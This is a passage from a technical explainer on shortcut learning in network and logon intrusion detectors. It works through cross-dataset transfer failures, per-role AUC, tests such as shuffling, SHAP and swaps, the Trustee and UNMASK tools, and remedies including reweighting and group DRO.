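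A fairer comparison uses the same features and a single attack type that occurs in both datasets. If a model does well when trained and tested on the same dataset but fails when tested on the other, missing features and unfamiliar attack types cannot be the main reason. Cantone and colleagues ran this comparison for 12 attack types and found no classifier that could transfer what it had learned about any one attack across all combinations of datasets.

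This often happened because each dataset contained only a narrow version of the attack. In the recalculated 2018 data, the mean packet length of the LOIC-HTTP flooding attack was always 140.571429 bytes, while in 2017 it varied across three clusters. The 105,550 Slowhttptest records from 2018 contained only 56 distinct combinations of feature values. A model that learns such values is learning the settings of one attack tool, which is a shortcut even though the records really are attacks.

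Slowloris, which keeps connections to a web server open, was the only attack that looked similar in both years. In tests using just two features, the MCC for detecting it fell by an average of 39% between datasets, compared with 84% for the other attacks. In *Transferability of machine learning models learned from public intrusion detection datasets*, Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2022) tested models trained on CIC-IDS2017 against the same mix of denial-of-service attacks, plus some variants. They concluded that perfect detection on a public dataset may not transfer in practice.

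Whether a model works on new data can also depend on which dataset it was trained on. For an FTP password-guessing attack, Cantone and colleagues' models trained on the original 2017 data did very well on the 2018 data, but those trained on the 2018 data had an MCC below 0.01 on the 2017 data, possibly because the 2018 attacks were a narrow subset of those from 2017. Averaging the two results would hide this difference.

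Hakim and colleagues attribute their models' failure to a shortcut based on port categories. Their decision tree relied most on whether a record had no destination port. Such records made up 40.5% of the attack traffic in Edge-IIoTset, but 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL-IIoT-2021.

Losing this clue would explain missed attacks, but false alarms were the larger problem. The published precision and recall imply that each of the four models classified about 99% of the benign traffic in WUSTL-IIoT-2021 as attacks. In Gotham, the decision tree classified 57% of the attacks and about 56% of the benign traffic as attacks, so it was hardly better than guessing. Benign traffic on the new networks may have resembled attacks in the training data, and in WUSTL-IIoT-2021 the missing flags may also have contributed. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

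### Why benign traffic must change too

Because Apruzzese and colleagues kept the benign traffic the same, the false positive rate did not change when they introduced new attacks. This design suits an organisation that wants to know how its own detector would handle attacks from elsewhere, but it cannot show whether a detector will flag ordinary activity at another site. *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) similarly distinguishes this design from a test on a completely new dataset.

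Combining datasets for training can create leakage. In another experiment, Apruzzese and colleagues trained detectors on benign traffic from one network and attacks from others, then tested them on held-out samples from the same mixture. The average F1 scores they report were all at least 0.986. A detector could achieve this by recognising which network a flow came from, just as a malware classifier can recognise which app store an app came from. Apruzzese and colleagues compared the features the detectors relied on and could not rule this out for datasets recorded with different tools.

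### Scoring within each host role

Even without a second site, developers can check how well a model separates attacks from benign activity on hosts with the same role. A rule based only on the role cannot separate them, although it may have an excellent score when all hosts are pooled.

In the invented training data, 95% of malicious logons come from admin hosts and 99.9% of benign ones come from other hosts. AUC is the share of random pairs of one malicious and one benign logon in which the malicious one scores higher, with ties counted as half. The role rule ranks about 95% of pairs correctly, because the malicious logon is from an admin host and the benign one is not. In almost all the remaining 5%, both logons come from hosts with the same role, so their scores tie. The pooled AUC is therefore about 0.95 + 0.05/2, or 0.97.

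Within the admin hosts, and within the other hosts, the rule gives every logon the same score, so its AUC in each group is 0.5. The table also includes the behaviour feature (reading stored passwords) and the naive Bayes model that combines it with the role.

| Model | All hosts | Admin hosts only | Other hosts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role only | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Behaviour only | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
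| Role and behaviour | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The role gives a higher pooled AUC than the behaviour, but within each role, only the behaviour helps to tell an administrator's normal work from an attack. Adding the role to the behaviour raises the pooled AUC without improving the ranking within either role.

A high AUC within each role doesn't rule out a problem with the alert threshold. The combined model has an AUC of 0.90 in both groups, but at a threshold of 0.5 its recall and false positive rate are both 100% for admin hosts and 0% for the others. Developers should also report both rates for each role at the threshold they plan to use.

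These scores need enough logons from enough different hosts in every group. Developers can't compute an AUC for a role with no known attacks, but they can still measure its false positive rate.

### Counting environments instead of events

A test on millions of events may cover only a few sites. Events from the same site share its equipment, habits and labelling, so adding more of them makes the score for that site more precise but gives little information about how the classifier would perform at other sites.

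Suppose a model passes at all four sites that developers kept out of training. "Passing" needs a definition set in advance, such as at least 80% recall with no more than ten false alarms a day. If the model would fail at a share p of all sites, the chance that four independently chosen sites would all pass is (1 − p)⁴. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

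p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) = 0.53

A model that passes at all four test sites could still fail at about half of all sites. This upper limit on the failure rate falls slowly as more sites are tested.

| Independent sites, all passed | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

The calculation assumes that the sites are independent and representative of those where the model will run. Public datasets often don't meet these conditions. Cantone and colleagues used four datasets from only two networks, both with benign traffic generated by the same method. Even if a model had passed every test, the limit would have been at least 78%.

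### A silent trial at the target site

A developer who wants to use the model at one site can test it there in a silent trial, in which the model scores live events but blocks nothing and sends no alerts to the staff who respond to attacks. A separate group of analysts reviews what it would have flagged. Such trials could fill a gap in the published evidence, because *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* found no evaluation in its survey that approximated live operation, even by replaying data as a stream.

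Developers should freeze the model and threshold before the trial starts, then count events and alerts for each host role. On the invented live network, the role rule would flag all 50,002 logons from admin hosts and none of the 950,018 from other hosts. These counts would make the problem obvious before anyone reviewed an alert.

For less extreme models, analysts can review a random sample of alerts from each role. A single sample from all alerts might contain almost none from roles that rarely trigger alerts. If analysts review 200 alerts from admin hosts and find no attacks, the precision for that role is probably below 1.5%. The sample should cover many hosts, because 200 alerts about one nightly backup job amount to one observation.

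Recall is much harder to measure, because a quiet trial may contain no attacks. If it contains three known attacks and the model detects all three, the model's true recall could still be as low as 37% at 95% confidence (0.05^(1/3)), even if the attacks are independent. The trial may also contain attacks that nobody knows about, and reviewing events that the model did not flag is unlikely to find them. In the invented example, 18 attacks come from hosts that the role rule ignores, and a random sample of 1,000 logons from those hosts has about a 2% chance of including one of them.

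Staged attacks can provide the missing cases. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend that network owners infect their own machines with the malware a detector is supposed to recognise and check whether it does. They could not do this because they did not control the networks in their datasets. The staged attacks should start from laptops and servers as well as admin hosts, and different people should carry them out. Otherwise a detector could pass the test by using the same shortcut that worked on the original red-team data.

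## Testing what the trained model relies on

A holdout on new hosts or sites can show that a model fails elsewhere, but not which fields caused the failure. To find that out, developers have to test the trained model itself. Training a second model to predict the host role shows whether the features contain the role, but the classifier may not rely on it.

Four tests can measure how much a trained model relies on a feature. The examples below apply them to the invented naive Bayes model that combines the role with the behaviour feature (reading stored passwords).

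### Shuffling the role

1. Score a test set and record the model's performance.
2. Shuffle the values in the role column among the records, leaving the labels and all other columns in place.
3. Score the records again without retraining the model.
4. Repeat with several random shuffles and average the change in performance.

At a threshold of 0.5, the model has 95% recall and 90.6% precision on test data that resemble the training data. Shuffling the role lowers both to about 1%, but lowers accuracy only from 99.85% to 98.0%. Shuffling the behaviour feature changes no alerts, because at this threshold they depend only on the role.

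The result also depends on the test data. On the live network, recall is already only 10%, and shuffling the role lowers it only to about 5%. The model uses the role as much as before, but the role no longer helps it find attacks. Counting the alerts that change is more informative here and requires no labels. Shuffling would remove about 95% of the 50,002 alerts and raise roughly as many new ones on other logons.

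### Retraining without the role

In an ablation test, developers remove a group of features, train a new model with the same settings, and compare the two models on the same test data. Removing the role lowers the AUC in the invented example from 0.99 to 0.90.

Ablation measures how well a model can do without the features. It is a poor measure of how much the original model relied on them, because the new model may use substitutes. Suppose the data also contain the two clues to the role introduced earlier, a remote-management port and contact with more than 20 machines that day. Without the role column, a model that made the best use of these clues and the behaviour feature would have an AUC of 0.98. Deleting the two clues as well would lower the AUC to 0.90, so developers who deleted only the role column might wrongly conclude that the role hardly matters.

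### Attributing a score with SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) starts from the difference between one record's score and the average score, and divides it among the features. For a set of features S, let v(S) be the average score when those features keep the record's values and the others take values from other records. With n features, the contribution of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

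The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. It equals the change in the score from fixing feature i, averaged over every possible order of fixing the features one at a time.

For the administrator's normal logon, the values are:

| Features fixed | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.010 |
| Role (admin host) | 0.666 |
| Behaviour (normal) | 0.007 |
| Both | 0.660 |

Fixing the role raises the score by 0.656 if done before fixing the behaviour and by 0.653 if done after. The role's contribution is the average of these, about 0.65. The behaviour contributes about −0.005, so the role accounts for nearly all of the score.

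These values depend on how SHAP fills in the missing features. The calculation above took their values from any record in the data. Another version takes them only from records similar to the one being explained. This avoids unrealistic combinations, but it can give credit to a feature the model ignores because that feature is correlated with one the model uses.

### Swapping the role

A swap changes the role of a real record but keeps the behaviour fixed. Changing the source of the administrator's normal logon from an admin host to an ordinary host lowers the logon's score from 0.66 to 0.0001. The same swap lowers a suspicious logon's score from 0.999 to 0.04. At a threshold of 0.5, a swap reverses the decision on every logon in the data.

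Some dependence on the role can be legitimate, so developers need to know how large the effect should be. On the invented live network, the odds of an attack are about 2.1 times as high for a logon from an admin host as for one from another host, but the swap changes the model's odds by a factor of about 19,000.

### When several fields reveal the role

Suppose every account used on an admin host has a name beginning with "adm-", and no other account does. A column for this prefix would be identical to the role column. A logistic regression with a small penalty on large weights would split the role's weight of 9.85 equally between the two columns. The table shows the results of testing one column alone and both together. The last two rows refer to a suspicious logon from an admin host.

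| Test | Measure | Before the test | One column | Both columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | Recall | 95% | 76% | 1% |
| Retraining | AUC | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| SHAP | Contribution to the log-odds | – | 4.87 | 9.75 |
| Swapping | Score | 0.999 | 0.85 | 0.04 |

Each test understates how much the model depends on the role when it covers only one of the two role columns. With SHAP, the behaviour contributes 5.87 to the log-odds of this logon, more than either role column alone, so it would rank first among single features. If ten identical columns shared the role's weight, each would contribute only about 1.

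A decision tree would obscure the columns' importance in a different way. It needs only one of the two identical columns, so the other would appear irrelevant in any test of the trained tree. A tree retrained without the column it had used would switch to the other.

Developers should therefore group all the fields that reveal the role and test them together. They can build the group by adding fields until a model can no longer predict the role from the remaining ones. For a swap, the safest method is to change the raw log and recalculate every feature, including averages and counts. Bai and colleagues' evasion test left the host averages largely unchanged, which shows the danger of omitting such features.

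However, some fields reflect both role and behaviour. The number of machines a host has contacted helps identify administrators, but it can also rise during lateral movement. Testers who lower this number when they swap the role also change the behaviour, while keeping it leaves part of the role in place. Running the swap both ways gives a range for the effect of the role.

### Impossible records

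Some swaps create records that could not occur. On many networks, staff can reach the most sensitive databases only through a jump server. If testers change the source of a logon to one of these databases from the jump server to a laptop, the record shows a successful connection that the network would have blocked. The model had no similar records in training, so its score for this one is a poor guide to how it scores real logons from laptops. Shuffling can also create impossible records, as can SHAP when it fills in values from unrelated records.

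Testers can avoid the problem by using real events. For example, an administrator could do the same permitted task from an admin workstation and from a laptop, and the testers could compare the two scores. They could also look for existing logons that differ in role but otherwise match closely, though these may be scarce if the training data contain only 99 benign logons from admin hosts.

### How Trustee copies a model into a small tree

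All four tests require a suspect. Trustee, a tool that Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, developed for network classifiers, can help to find one. It trains a decision tree to imitate a model whose workings are hard to inspect, so that an expert can read the tree's rules:

1. Run the training data through the model and record its decisions, which replace the true labels.
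2. Draw a random sample, for example 30% of the data, and train a decision tree on part of it to reproduce the decisions.
3. Test the tree on the rest of the sample. Add the records on which it disagrees with the model to the data again, so that later trees are more likely to get them right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 50 times, and keep the tree that copies the model best.
5. Prune this tree to the branches that cover the most records, for example the top ten.
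6. Repeat the whole procedure, for example ten times, and choose the tree that agrees most often with the others.

Trustee uses a score called fidelity to measure how well a tree copies the model. For a classifier, fidelity is the F1 score of the tree's decisions, with the model's decisions treated as the correct answers. For a model that outputs a number, fidelity is R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the tree reproduces.

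A tree can have high fidelity without using the same information as the model. In the invented example, a tree with a single split on the role would have a fidelity of 1 at a threshold of 0.5, even though the behaviour also affects the model's scores.

Trustee describes the model as a whole, while SHAP explains one score at a time. Jacobs and colleagues warn that explanations of single decisions can mislead, depending on which decisions a developer examines. The two methods can complement each other, and Kumar and Thing (2024) applied both to deep-learning intrusion detectors.

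### The shortcuts Trustee found

Jacobs and colleagues tested seven published models whose code and data were available. The trees they extracted had a fidelity of 0.99 or 1.00 in every case.

One of the models was a neural network that distinguishes VPN traffic from other traffic using the first 784 bytes of each session. Its published precision and recall were at least 99.9%. Trustee reproduced all its decisions on the test data with a decision tree that checked only bytes 43, 47 and 49. These bytes had different meanings in the two classes because the dataset stored every non-VPN session with an Ethernet header at the start, but about 90% of the VPN sessions without one. Byte 49 was therefore usually the protocol number in VPN sessions and part of a hardware address in non-VPN sessions.

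To check this explanation, Jacobs and colleagues changed bytes in the VPN sessions to resemble those in ordinary ones.

| Bytes changed | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

Changing the three bytes had no effect, even though the tree had copied the network perfectly using them. The network could use neighbouring bytes that revealed the same difference. If the researchers had stopped after this test, they might have concluded that the network did not rely on the headers.

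A random forest trained on CIC-IDS2017 had a different weakness. Trustee's full tree had 899 nodes, but a version pruned to three branches identified every Heartbleed attack from a single feature, the size of the largest packet sent by the victim. Heartbleed is a flaw that makes a server send back parts of its memory. When the researchers removed this feature, the total time between the victim's packets identified the attacks almost as well. This time was unusually long because the recorded attacks had left connections open between requests.

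The researchers then generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks that closed the connection after each theft of data. The random forest detected none of them. The new attacks had packets similar in size to those in the original attacks, so the small tree would probably have flagged them. The tree had reproduced the forest's decisions on the original data but was a poor guide to its decisions on new attacks.

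The third model, nPrintML, uses each bit of the packet headers as a separate feature, 4,480 in all. It had an F1 of 0.999 on CIC-IDS2017. The tree's main splits used the TTL, which differed between attack and benign traffic because the attacks came from outside the network and the benign traffic from inside. Jacobs and colleagues repeatedly removed the most important fields and retrained the model. Its F1 was still 0.990 when only the TCP option bits remained.

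On traffic from a university campus, the original nPrintML model detected none of 1,344 denial-of-service flows and 14% of 1,366 port scans. Its average F1 was 0.282. The labels came from Suricata, a mostly rule-based detector, so some may be wrong. But the tree helps explain the missed port scans. It identified port scans by the absence of a second packet, and most scans on the campus network had one.

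For Kitsune, which gives traffic an anomaly score, the tree relied mainly on the number of packets in a given period. The researchers spaced out some of the packets in a recording of the Mirai malware, and the scores fell to the level of benign traffic. A high packet rate is a real sign of a flood, but a detector that depends on it can miss a slower attack.

Jacobs and colleagues caution that the models they tested are not representative of the field, and that failing to find a shortcut does not prove a model trustworthy. Trustee also requires an expert who can tell whether a rule makes sense. *Beyond the Wrapper* applies Trustee to malware classifiers that inspect files without running them, and reports that these classifiers often rely on packing and metadata.

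Trustee would be harder to use on logon data because attacks are rare. It keeps the branches that cover the most records, so it could remove a branch that contains every attack. The method assumes balanced classes, so developers would first have to sample the data to make attacks more common.

### How UNMASK searches for shortcuts in text

UNMASK automates more of the search. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested it mainly on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The method has four main stages:

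1. **Propose patterns.** A language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests superficial patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. One such pattern is a negative word in the second sentence.
2. **Check the data.** After correcting faulty programs and merging duplicates, UNMASK runs the rest on 5,000 training examples. It keeps patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another, and selects the ten with the highest combined score for strength, frequency and precision.
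3. **Screen the classifier.** For each pattern, UNMASK takes examples that contain it but have a different label from the one it usually accompanies. It checks whether the classifier predicts the usual label more often for these examples than for examples without the pattern.
4. **Intervene.** A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The pattern's program confirms the removal, and another language model checks the label. UNMASK then compares the classifier's predictions before and after the edit. The classifier counts as relying on the pattern if its probability for the associated label drops by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

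On MNLI, the first stage proposed 625 patterns, and all ten that UNMASK selected passed the screening. The final stage confirmed nine of them for the language model BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same verdicts in all three training runs. The table shows four of the patterns and the average reported change in the probability of the label associated with each.

| Pattern | Odds ratio | Change (points) | Edited pairs | BERT relies on it | RoBERTa relies on it |
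|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | Yes | Yes |
| Negative word in the second sentence | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | Yes | Yes |
| "Is" or a similar word in the first sentence, "no" or "none" in the second | 5.39 | −6.8 | 78 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | No | No |

The pattern in the last row has the strongest association with its label, but UNMASK did not confirm that either model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. The principle is sound, but this row is weak evidence for it because the models may still use the pattern. The average change was almost as large as for negative words, and with only 27 pairs the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting it.

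On two datasets of film reviews, UNMASK could test 13 word patterns strongly associated with positive or negative reviews, and it found no reliance on any of them. Average changes were below one percentage point. The edits had to preserve the sentiment, so the classifier could probably still recognise it from other words. The experiment used only one model and one training run.

UNMASK also selected ten patterns in online comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. The patterns included religious and racial terms, although the method had no labels for the groups mentioned. Both models relied on all ten, and removing them lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 24 to 67 percentage points. But UNMASK often removed several patterns from a comment at once, so these figures are upper limits on the effect of each. In a test that removed one pattern at a time, nine of the ten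 still affected BERT.

The conclusions depend on the quality of the edits. A reviewer checked 100 accepted edits from the two main datasets and found that 94 preserved the correct label and 98 removed the pattern. The method also can't find shortcuts, such as writing style, that are hard to express as a simple true-or-false program.

### Adapting UNMASK to logs

Patterns in logs are easy to write as programs, for example "the source host used port 3389 and contacted more than 20 machines today". Several other parts of the method would have to change:

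- **The split.** The two parts of the data should contain different hosts, and preferably different attack campaigns, so that a peculiarity of one host cannot seem to replicate.
- **The edits.** A program would have to change the raw events, recalculate all the features and reject records that the network does not allow.
- **The labels.** A reader can judge whether an edited sentence still contradicts another, but nobody can tell from a logon record alone whether an edited logon would still be malicious. Staged attacks that repeat the same actions from different hosts would provide more reliable pairs.
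- **The threshold for an effect.** When attacks are rare, useful alert thresholds may be very low. If a swap reduces a score from 0.02 to 0.0001, the change is less than three percentage points, but it could decide whether an analyst sees the logon. Changes in log-odds or in the number of alerts would be better measures.

The significance test would also need to treat all the edited logons from one host as a group.

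### Can explanations reveal an unsuspected shortcut?

A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on the host role can check for it directly. It is less clear whether explanations help a developer who doesn't know which feature to suspect. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested this with X-rays and photographs of dogs. The researchers trained image classifiers to rely on an artificial clue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) and compared them with classifiers that did not use it.

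The researchers tested three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution highlights the parts of an image that affect the prediction, concept activation measures the influence of a concept the user specifies, and training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. When the researchers knew the clue and chose images that contained it, feature attribution and concept activation could reveal reliance on the tag or the stripes, but they worked poorly for the blur. Feature attribution also tended to highlight the tag in classifiers that did not use it, so it could raise false alarms.

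Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations from the two kinds of classifier on images without the clue, to imitate a developer who did not know about it. They concluded that the explanations did not reveal the problem. But for the tag, three of the four attribution methods had similarity scores between 0.32 and 0.42, mostly within the range the paper calls weak similarity. The explanations therefore differed, although a developer with only the faulty classifier would have nothing to compare them with.

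Their study of 200 people is stronger evidence. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Those who had not been warned about the possible clues gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds. The explanations made them somewhat more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifier. Among those who had been warned, only participants shown concept activation explanations rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

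*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may work even when the clue is unknown. It proposes a method for comparing all types of explanation on this task. Adebayo and colleagues limit their findings to images and say it is unclear whether the findings apply to other kinds of data.

Trustee's results are a partial counterexample from network security. Its tree for the VPN classifier pointed to three bytes with no obvious connection to VPNs, which led the researchers to the missing headers. The researchers still had to trace the bytes back to the raw recordings to understand their meaning. A proxy for the admin role could be harder to spot, because the number of machines contacted would look like a sensible sign of lateral movement in any explanation.

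## Removing a shortcut once it is found

Developers can remove a shortcut by changing the data, the features or the training method. Changing the data usually takes the most work, but it is the only one of the three that adds information. The other two depend on what the existing records contain about administrators' normal work and attacks from ordinary hosts.

### Collecting the missing combinations

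The invented training data has only 99 benign logons from admin hosts and 50 malicious ones from other hosts. Benign admin-host logons are easier to add, because a working network produces them every day. Adding 5,106 would raise the admin share of benign logons from 0.1% to 5%, matching the live network, and cut the admin role's likelihood ratio from 950 to 19.

If the suspicious behaviour (reading stored passwords) is as rare in the new logons as in the old ones, the naive Bayes score of an administrator's normal logon falls from 0.66 to 0.036. A suspicious logon from a laptop scores 0.039, so the ranking is correct again, but by a small margin. At a threshold of 0.5, the model would raise about 500 alerts on the live network instead of 50,002. It would still miss every attack from an ordinary host, because the remaining ratio of 19 reflects where the red team chose to work.

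To correct that, someone has to stage attacks from laptops and servers. The number of different hosts, attackers and days matters more than the number of records. A script that repeats one attack 900 times from one laptop would fill the gap in the table, but it would also give the model a new machine to memorise.

Adding records can also introduce a new shortcut. If the original data come from January and the added records are all benign logons from March, the classifier can use the date to label March logons benign. Each new collection should therefore include both attacks and normal work, recorded with the same software.

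### LMDG as an example

In *LMDG*, Mabrouk, Hatem and colleagues (2025) present a system that generates lateral movement data on demand. They used it to simulate a small company with 25 virtual machines for 25 days. The resulting dataset has 35 multi-stage attacks based on seven scenarios, and malicious events make up less than 1% of the activity. Caldera, MITRE's attack-automation platform, runs the attacks through small programs called agents on the compromised machines.

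The labels come from these agents, in four steps:

1. The system records each agent's process number and the start and end time of each attack step.
2. It searches the Windows logs for every program that the agent started in that time, every program that those programs started, and so on.
3. It labels log events from any of these programs as malicious, and adds the scenario and attack step.
4. It uses the Windows firewall log to match network connections to the same programs.

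This method avoids the main fault of host-based labelling because it still labels a compromised machine's routine traffic as benign. Mabrouk and colleagues argue that it is the most accurate automatic method, but they leave quantitative checks of the dataset for later. Like the process-based labels for OpTC, it may miss attacks carried out through a built-in Windows service.

All 35 attacks begin with a connection from outside to the same SSH server, followed by a step to another internal machine. They then diverge, with up to seven steps across different hosts and subnets. A model could still detect every attack by learning that connections from the SSH server are malicious, unless the benign data contain enough such connections.

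Other clues need checking. Only 11 of the 22 user accounts produce benign activity, so the account name reveals the label of any attack that uses one of the other 11. The date is another possible clue, because all the attacks fall within a ten-day period. Mabrouk and colleagues removed the agents' control traffic to make the data more realistic, but their example shows agents running under names such as splunkd_A2.exe. If these names remain in the logs, a detector that reads program names could memorise them.

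Developers could configure the generator to fill specific gaps by scripting administrators' daily work and starting some attacks from ordinary workstations. Simulated administrators would still be a poor substitute for real ones, because a script contains only the habits its writer thought of.

### Deleting fields or making them relative

Deleting a host name or address is simple, but other fields may still reveal the host's role, and the deleted field may have been useful. Hakim and colleagues cite a study that removed IP addresses and ports to make its features depend more on behaviour, but they call the result only "presumably more transferable". Deletion can also leave an attack undetected, as when recall for DNS beaconing fell to zero in Roy and Minu's experiment.

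Developers can keep the useful part of a field by replacing it with a relative value. For example, they can replace the time 02:14 with "17 minutes after this account's previous logon", which means the same thing in any week. But a poorly chosen reference point can preserve the shortcut. If the attacks started an hour into each recording, "seconds since the recording began" predicts the label just as well as the clock time did.

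### Comparing a host with others of its role

Developers can also measure how unusual a host is for its role. A common formula is z = (x − m)/s, where x is the host's value and m and s are the mean and standard deviation for hosts of the same role.

Suppose admin hosts contact an average of 40 machines a day (standard deviation 10) and laptops contact an average of 4 (standard deviation 2). The table compares a fixed limit of 20 machines with a limit of z = 3. All the numbers are invented.

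| Host and day | Machines contacted | Alert above 20 machines | z | Alert above z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admin host, normal | 45 | Yes | 0.5 | No |
| Admin host, with an intruder | 60 | Yes | 2 | No |
| Laptop, normal | 5 | No | 0.5 | No |
| Laptop, with an intruder | 12 | No | 4 | Yes |

The relative measure removes the false alarm on the admin host and catches the intruder on the laptop. But it misses the intruder on the admin host, who can contact 30 more machines than average before raising an alert, compared with six from a laptop. An intruder who uses an administrator's account to reach only the machines that the administrator normally manages would not stand out. Developers should therefore keep some signs of attack that do not depend on the role, such as reading stored passwords.

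Small groups cause another problem. When the mean and standard deviation are calculated from n hosts, including the one being scored, z cannot exceed √(n − 1), so no host in a group of ten or fewer can exceed a limit of 3. For example, if four jump servers contact 40, 42, 38 and 100 machines, the mean is 55 and the standard deviation is 26, so the busiest server has a z of only 1.73. Calculating the mean and standard deviation from an earlier period, or without the host being scored, avoids this.

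Each machine's role should come from an inventory. If a program assigns roles from recent behaviour, it may reclassify a compromised laptop as an admin host when the laptop starts contacting dozens of machines, and the laptop's activity then looks normal.

### Reweighting the logons

Reweighting leaves the records unchanged but makes some count more than others in training. To make role r independent of label y, developers can give each record this weight:

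w(r, y) = p(r) p(y) / p(r, y)

Here p(r, y) is the share of records with that role and label, and p(r) and p(y) are the overall shares of the role and the label. For admin hosts and malicious logons, this is 0.01049 × 0.01/0.0095 = 0.011. The invented training data give the following weights:

| Source and label | Logons | Weight of each | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admin host, malicious | 950 | 0.011 | 10.5 |
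| Admin host, benign | 99 | 10.49 | 1,038.5 |
| Other host, malicious | 50 | 19.79 | 989.5 |
| Other host, benign | 98,901 | 0.991 | 97,961.5 |

In the weighted data, admin hosts account for about 1.05% of both malicious logons (10.5 of 1,000) and benign ones (1,038.5 of 99,000). The role's likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and a logistic regression trained on this data gives the role a coefficient of zero.

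Unlike deleting the role column, reweighting also removes the shortcut through other features that reveal the role. In this example, the remote-management port and the high number of machines contacted predict attacks only because they reveal the role. Once reweighting makes the role independent of the label, these features are independent of the label too, and their combined likelihood ratio falls from about 357 to 1. Reweighting uses the role only during training, to set the weights.

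The naive Bayes model now gives every suspicious logon a score of 0.45, whichever host it comes from. At the old threshold of 0.5 it would raise no alerts, so developers have to choose a new one. At a threshold of 0.4, it would raise 10,016 alerts and catch 16 of the 20 live attacks, the same as the behaviour rule.

This also discards the small amount of real evidence in the role, which has a ratio of 2 on the live network. Developers who know the live shares can instead choose weights that produce that ratio. They can easily measure the benign share but would have to estimate the share of attacks that come from admin hosts.

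### Why 50 logons are too few

After reweighting, the 50 malicious logons from ordinary hosts make up 99% of the malicious class's total weight. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a standard measure of how much information remains. For the 1,000 malicious logons, it is about 51.

A smaller effective sample makes every estimate less certain. With 1,000 independent logons, the share that shows the suspicious behaviour is 80%, give or take 2.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. With an effective sample of 51, the margin is about 11 points. If the 50 logons came from three laptops on one afternoon, the uncertainty would be even greater.

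Reweighting also makes a single wrong label more damaging. A benign logon mistakenly included among the 50 counts about 1,800 times as much as one included among the 950. If all 50 came from one laptop, a rule that matches that laptop would have a weighted recall of 99%, and reweighting would have replaced the admin-host shortcut with another one.

### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts the emphasis on each group during training. Developers divide the records into groups, here the four combinations of role and label. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of how wrong the model's scores are. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead minimise the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

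minimise over θ: max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; x, y)

θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓ is the loss on one record, and the sum runs over the n_g records in group g. In the invented data, the role rule classifies two groups perfectly and gets every record in the other two wrong. The behaviour rule is right for 80% of the malicious logons and 99% of the benign ones in both roles, so its accuracy in its worst group is 80%, compared with 0% for the role rule.

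Group DRO can fail when a large neural network memorises its training data. The training loss is then close to zero even in the worst group, so there is little left to correct. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO needed strong regularisation, such as stopping training early, to limit how closely the model fits its training data. The table gives test accuracy in the worst group for two image datasets and one dataset of sentence pairs.

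| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Ordinary training, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With early stopping, group DRO lowered average accuracy by less than three points compared with ordinary training. The smallest group in Waterbirds had only 56 training images, about as many as the 50 rare logons, but those bird photographs probably vary more than logons from one exercise do.

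Results are less reliable with even smaller groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared several corrections on images. In most of its tests, the smallest groups had eight training images and two validation images. Group DRO raised the average of the group accuracies in all nine tests, by 0.3 to 17.3 points, but in one test accuracy in the worst group fell from 7.3% to 4.8%. With two validation images, one mistake changes a group's accuracy by 50 points, which makes it hard to tell which version of a model is best. Delzer and Bender also applied group DRO to models that had already learned the shortcut, which may have reduced its effect.

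The method that did best in six of the nine tests generated altered images and used a second model to label them. This second model stood in for a human expert, and the researchers had trained it on balanced data without the shortcut. The method therefore used information that the others lacked. Developers would gain a similar advantage by staging new attacks.

Group DRO can also worsen the effects of bad labels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that a model may overfit a group with unusually noisy labels. Host-based labelling could create such a group, because it marks an administrator's software updates as attacks. The loss on these updates would remain high, so training would concentrate on them.

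### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains on data from several environments and tries to learn a representation for which the same classifier is the best possible one in all of them. Suppose the admin role has likelihood ratios of 950, 12 and 0.4 on three networks, while the suspicious behaviour has a ratio of 80 on all of them. The best weight for the role differs between networks, so IRM should discard the role and keep the behaviour.

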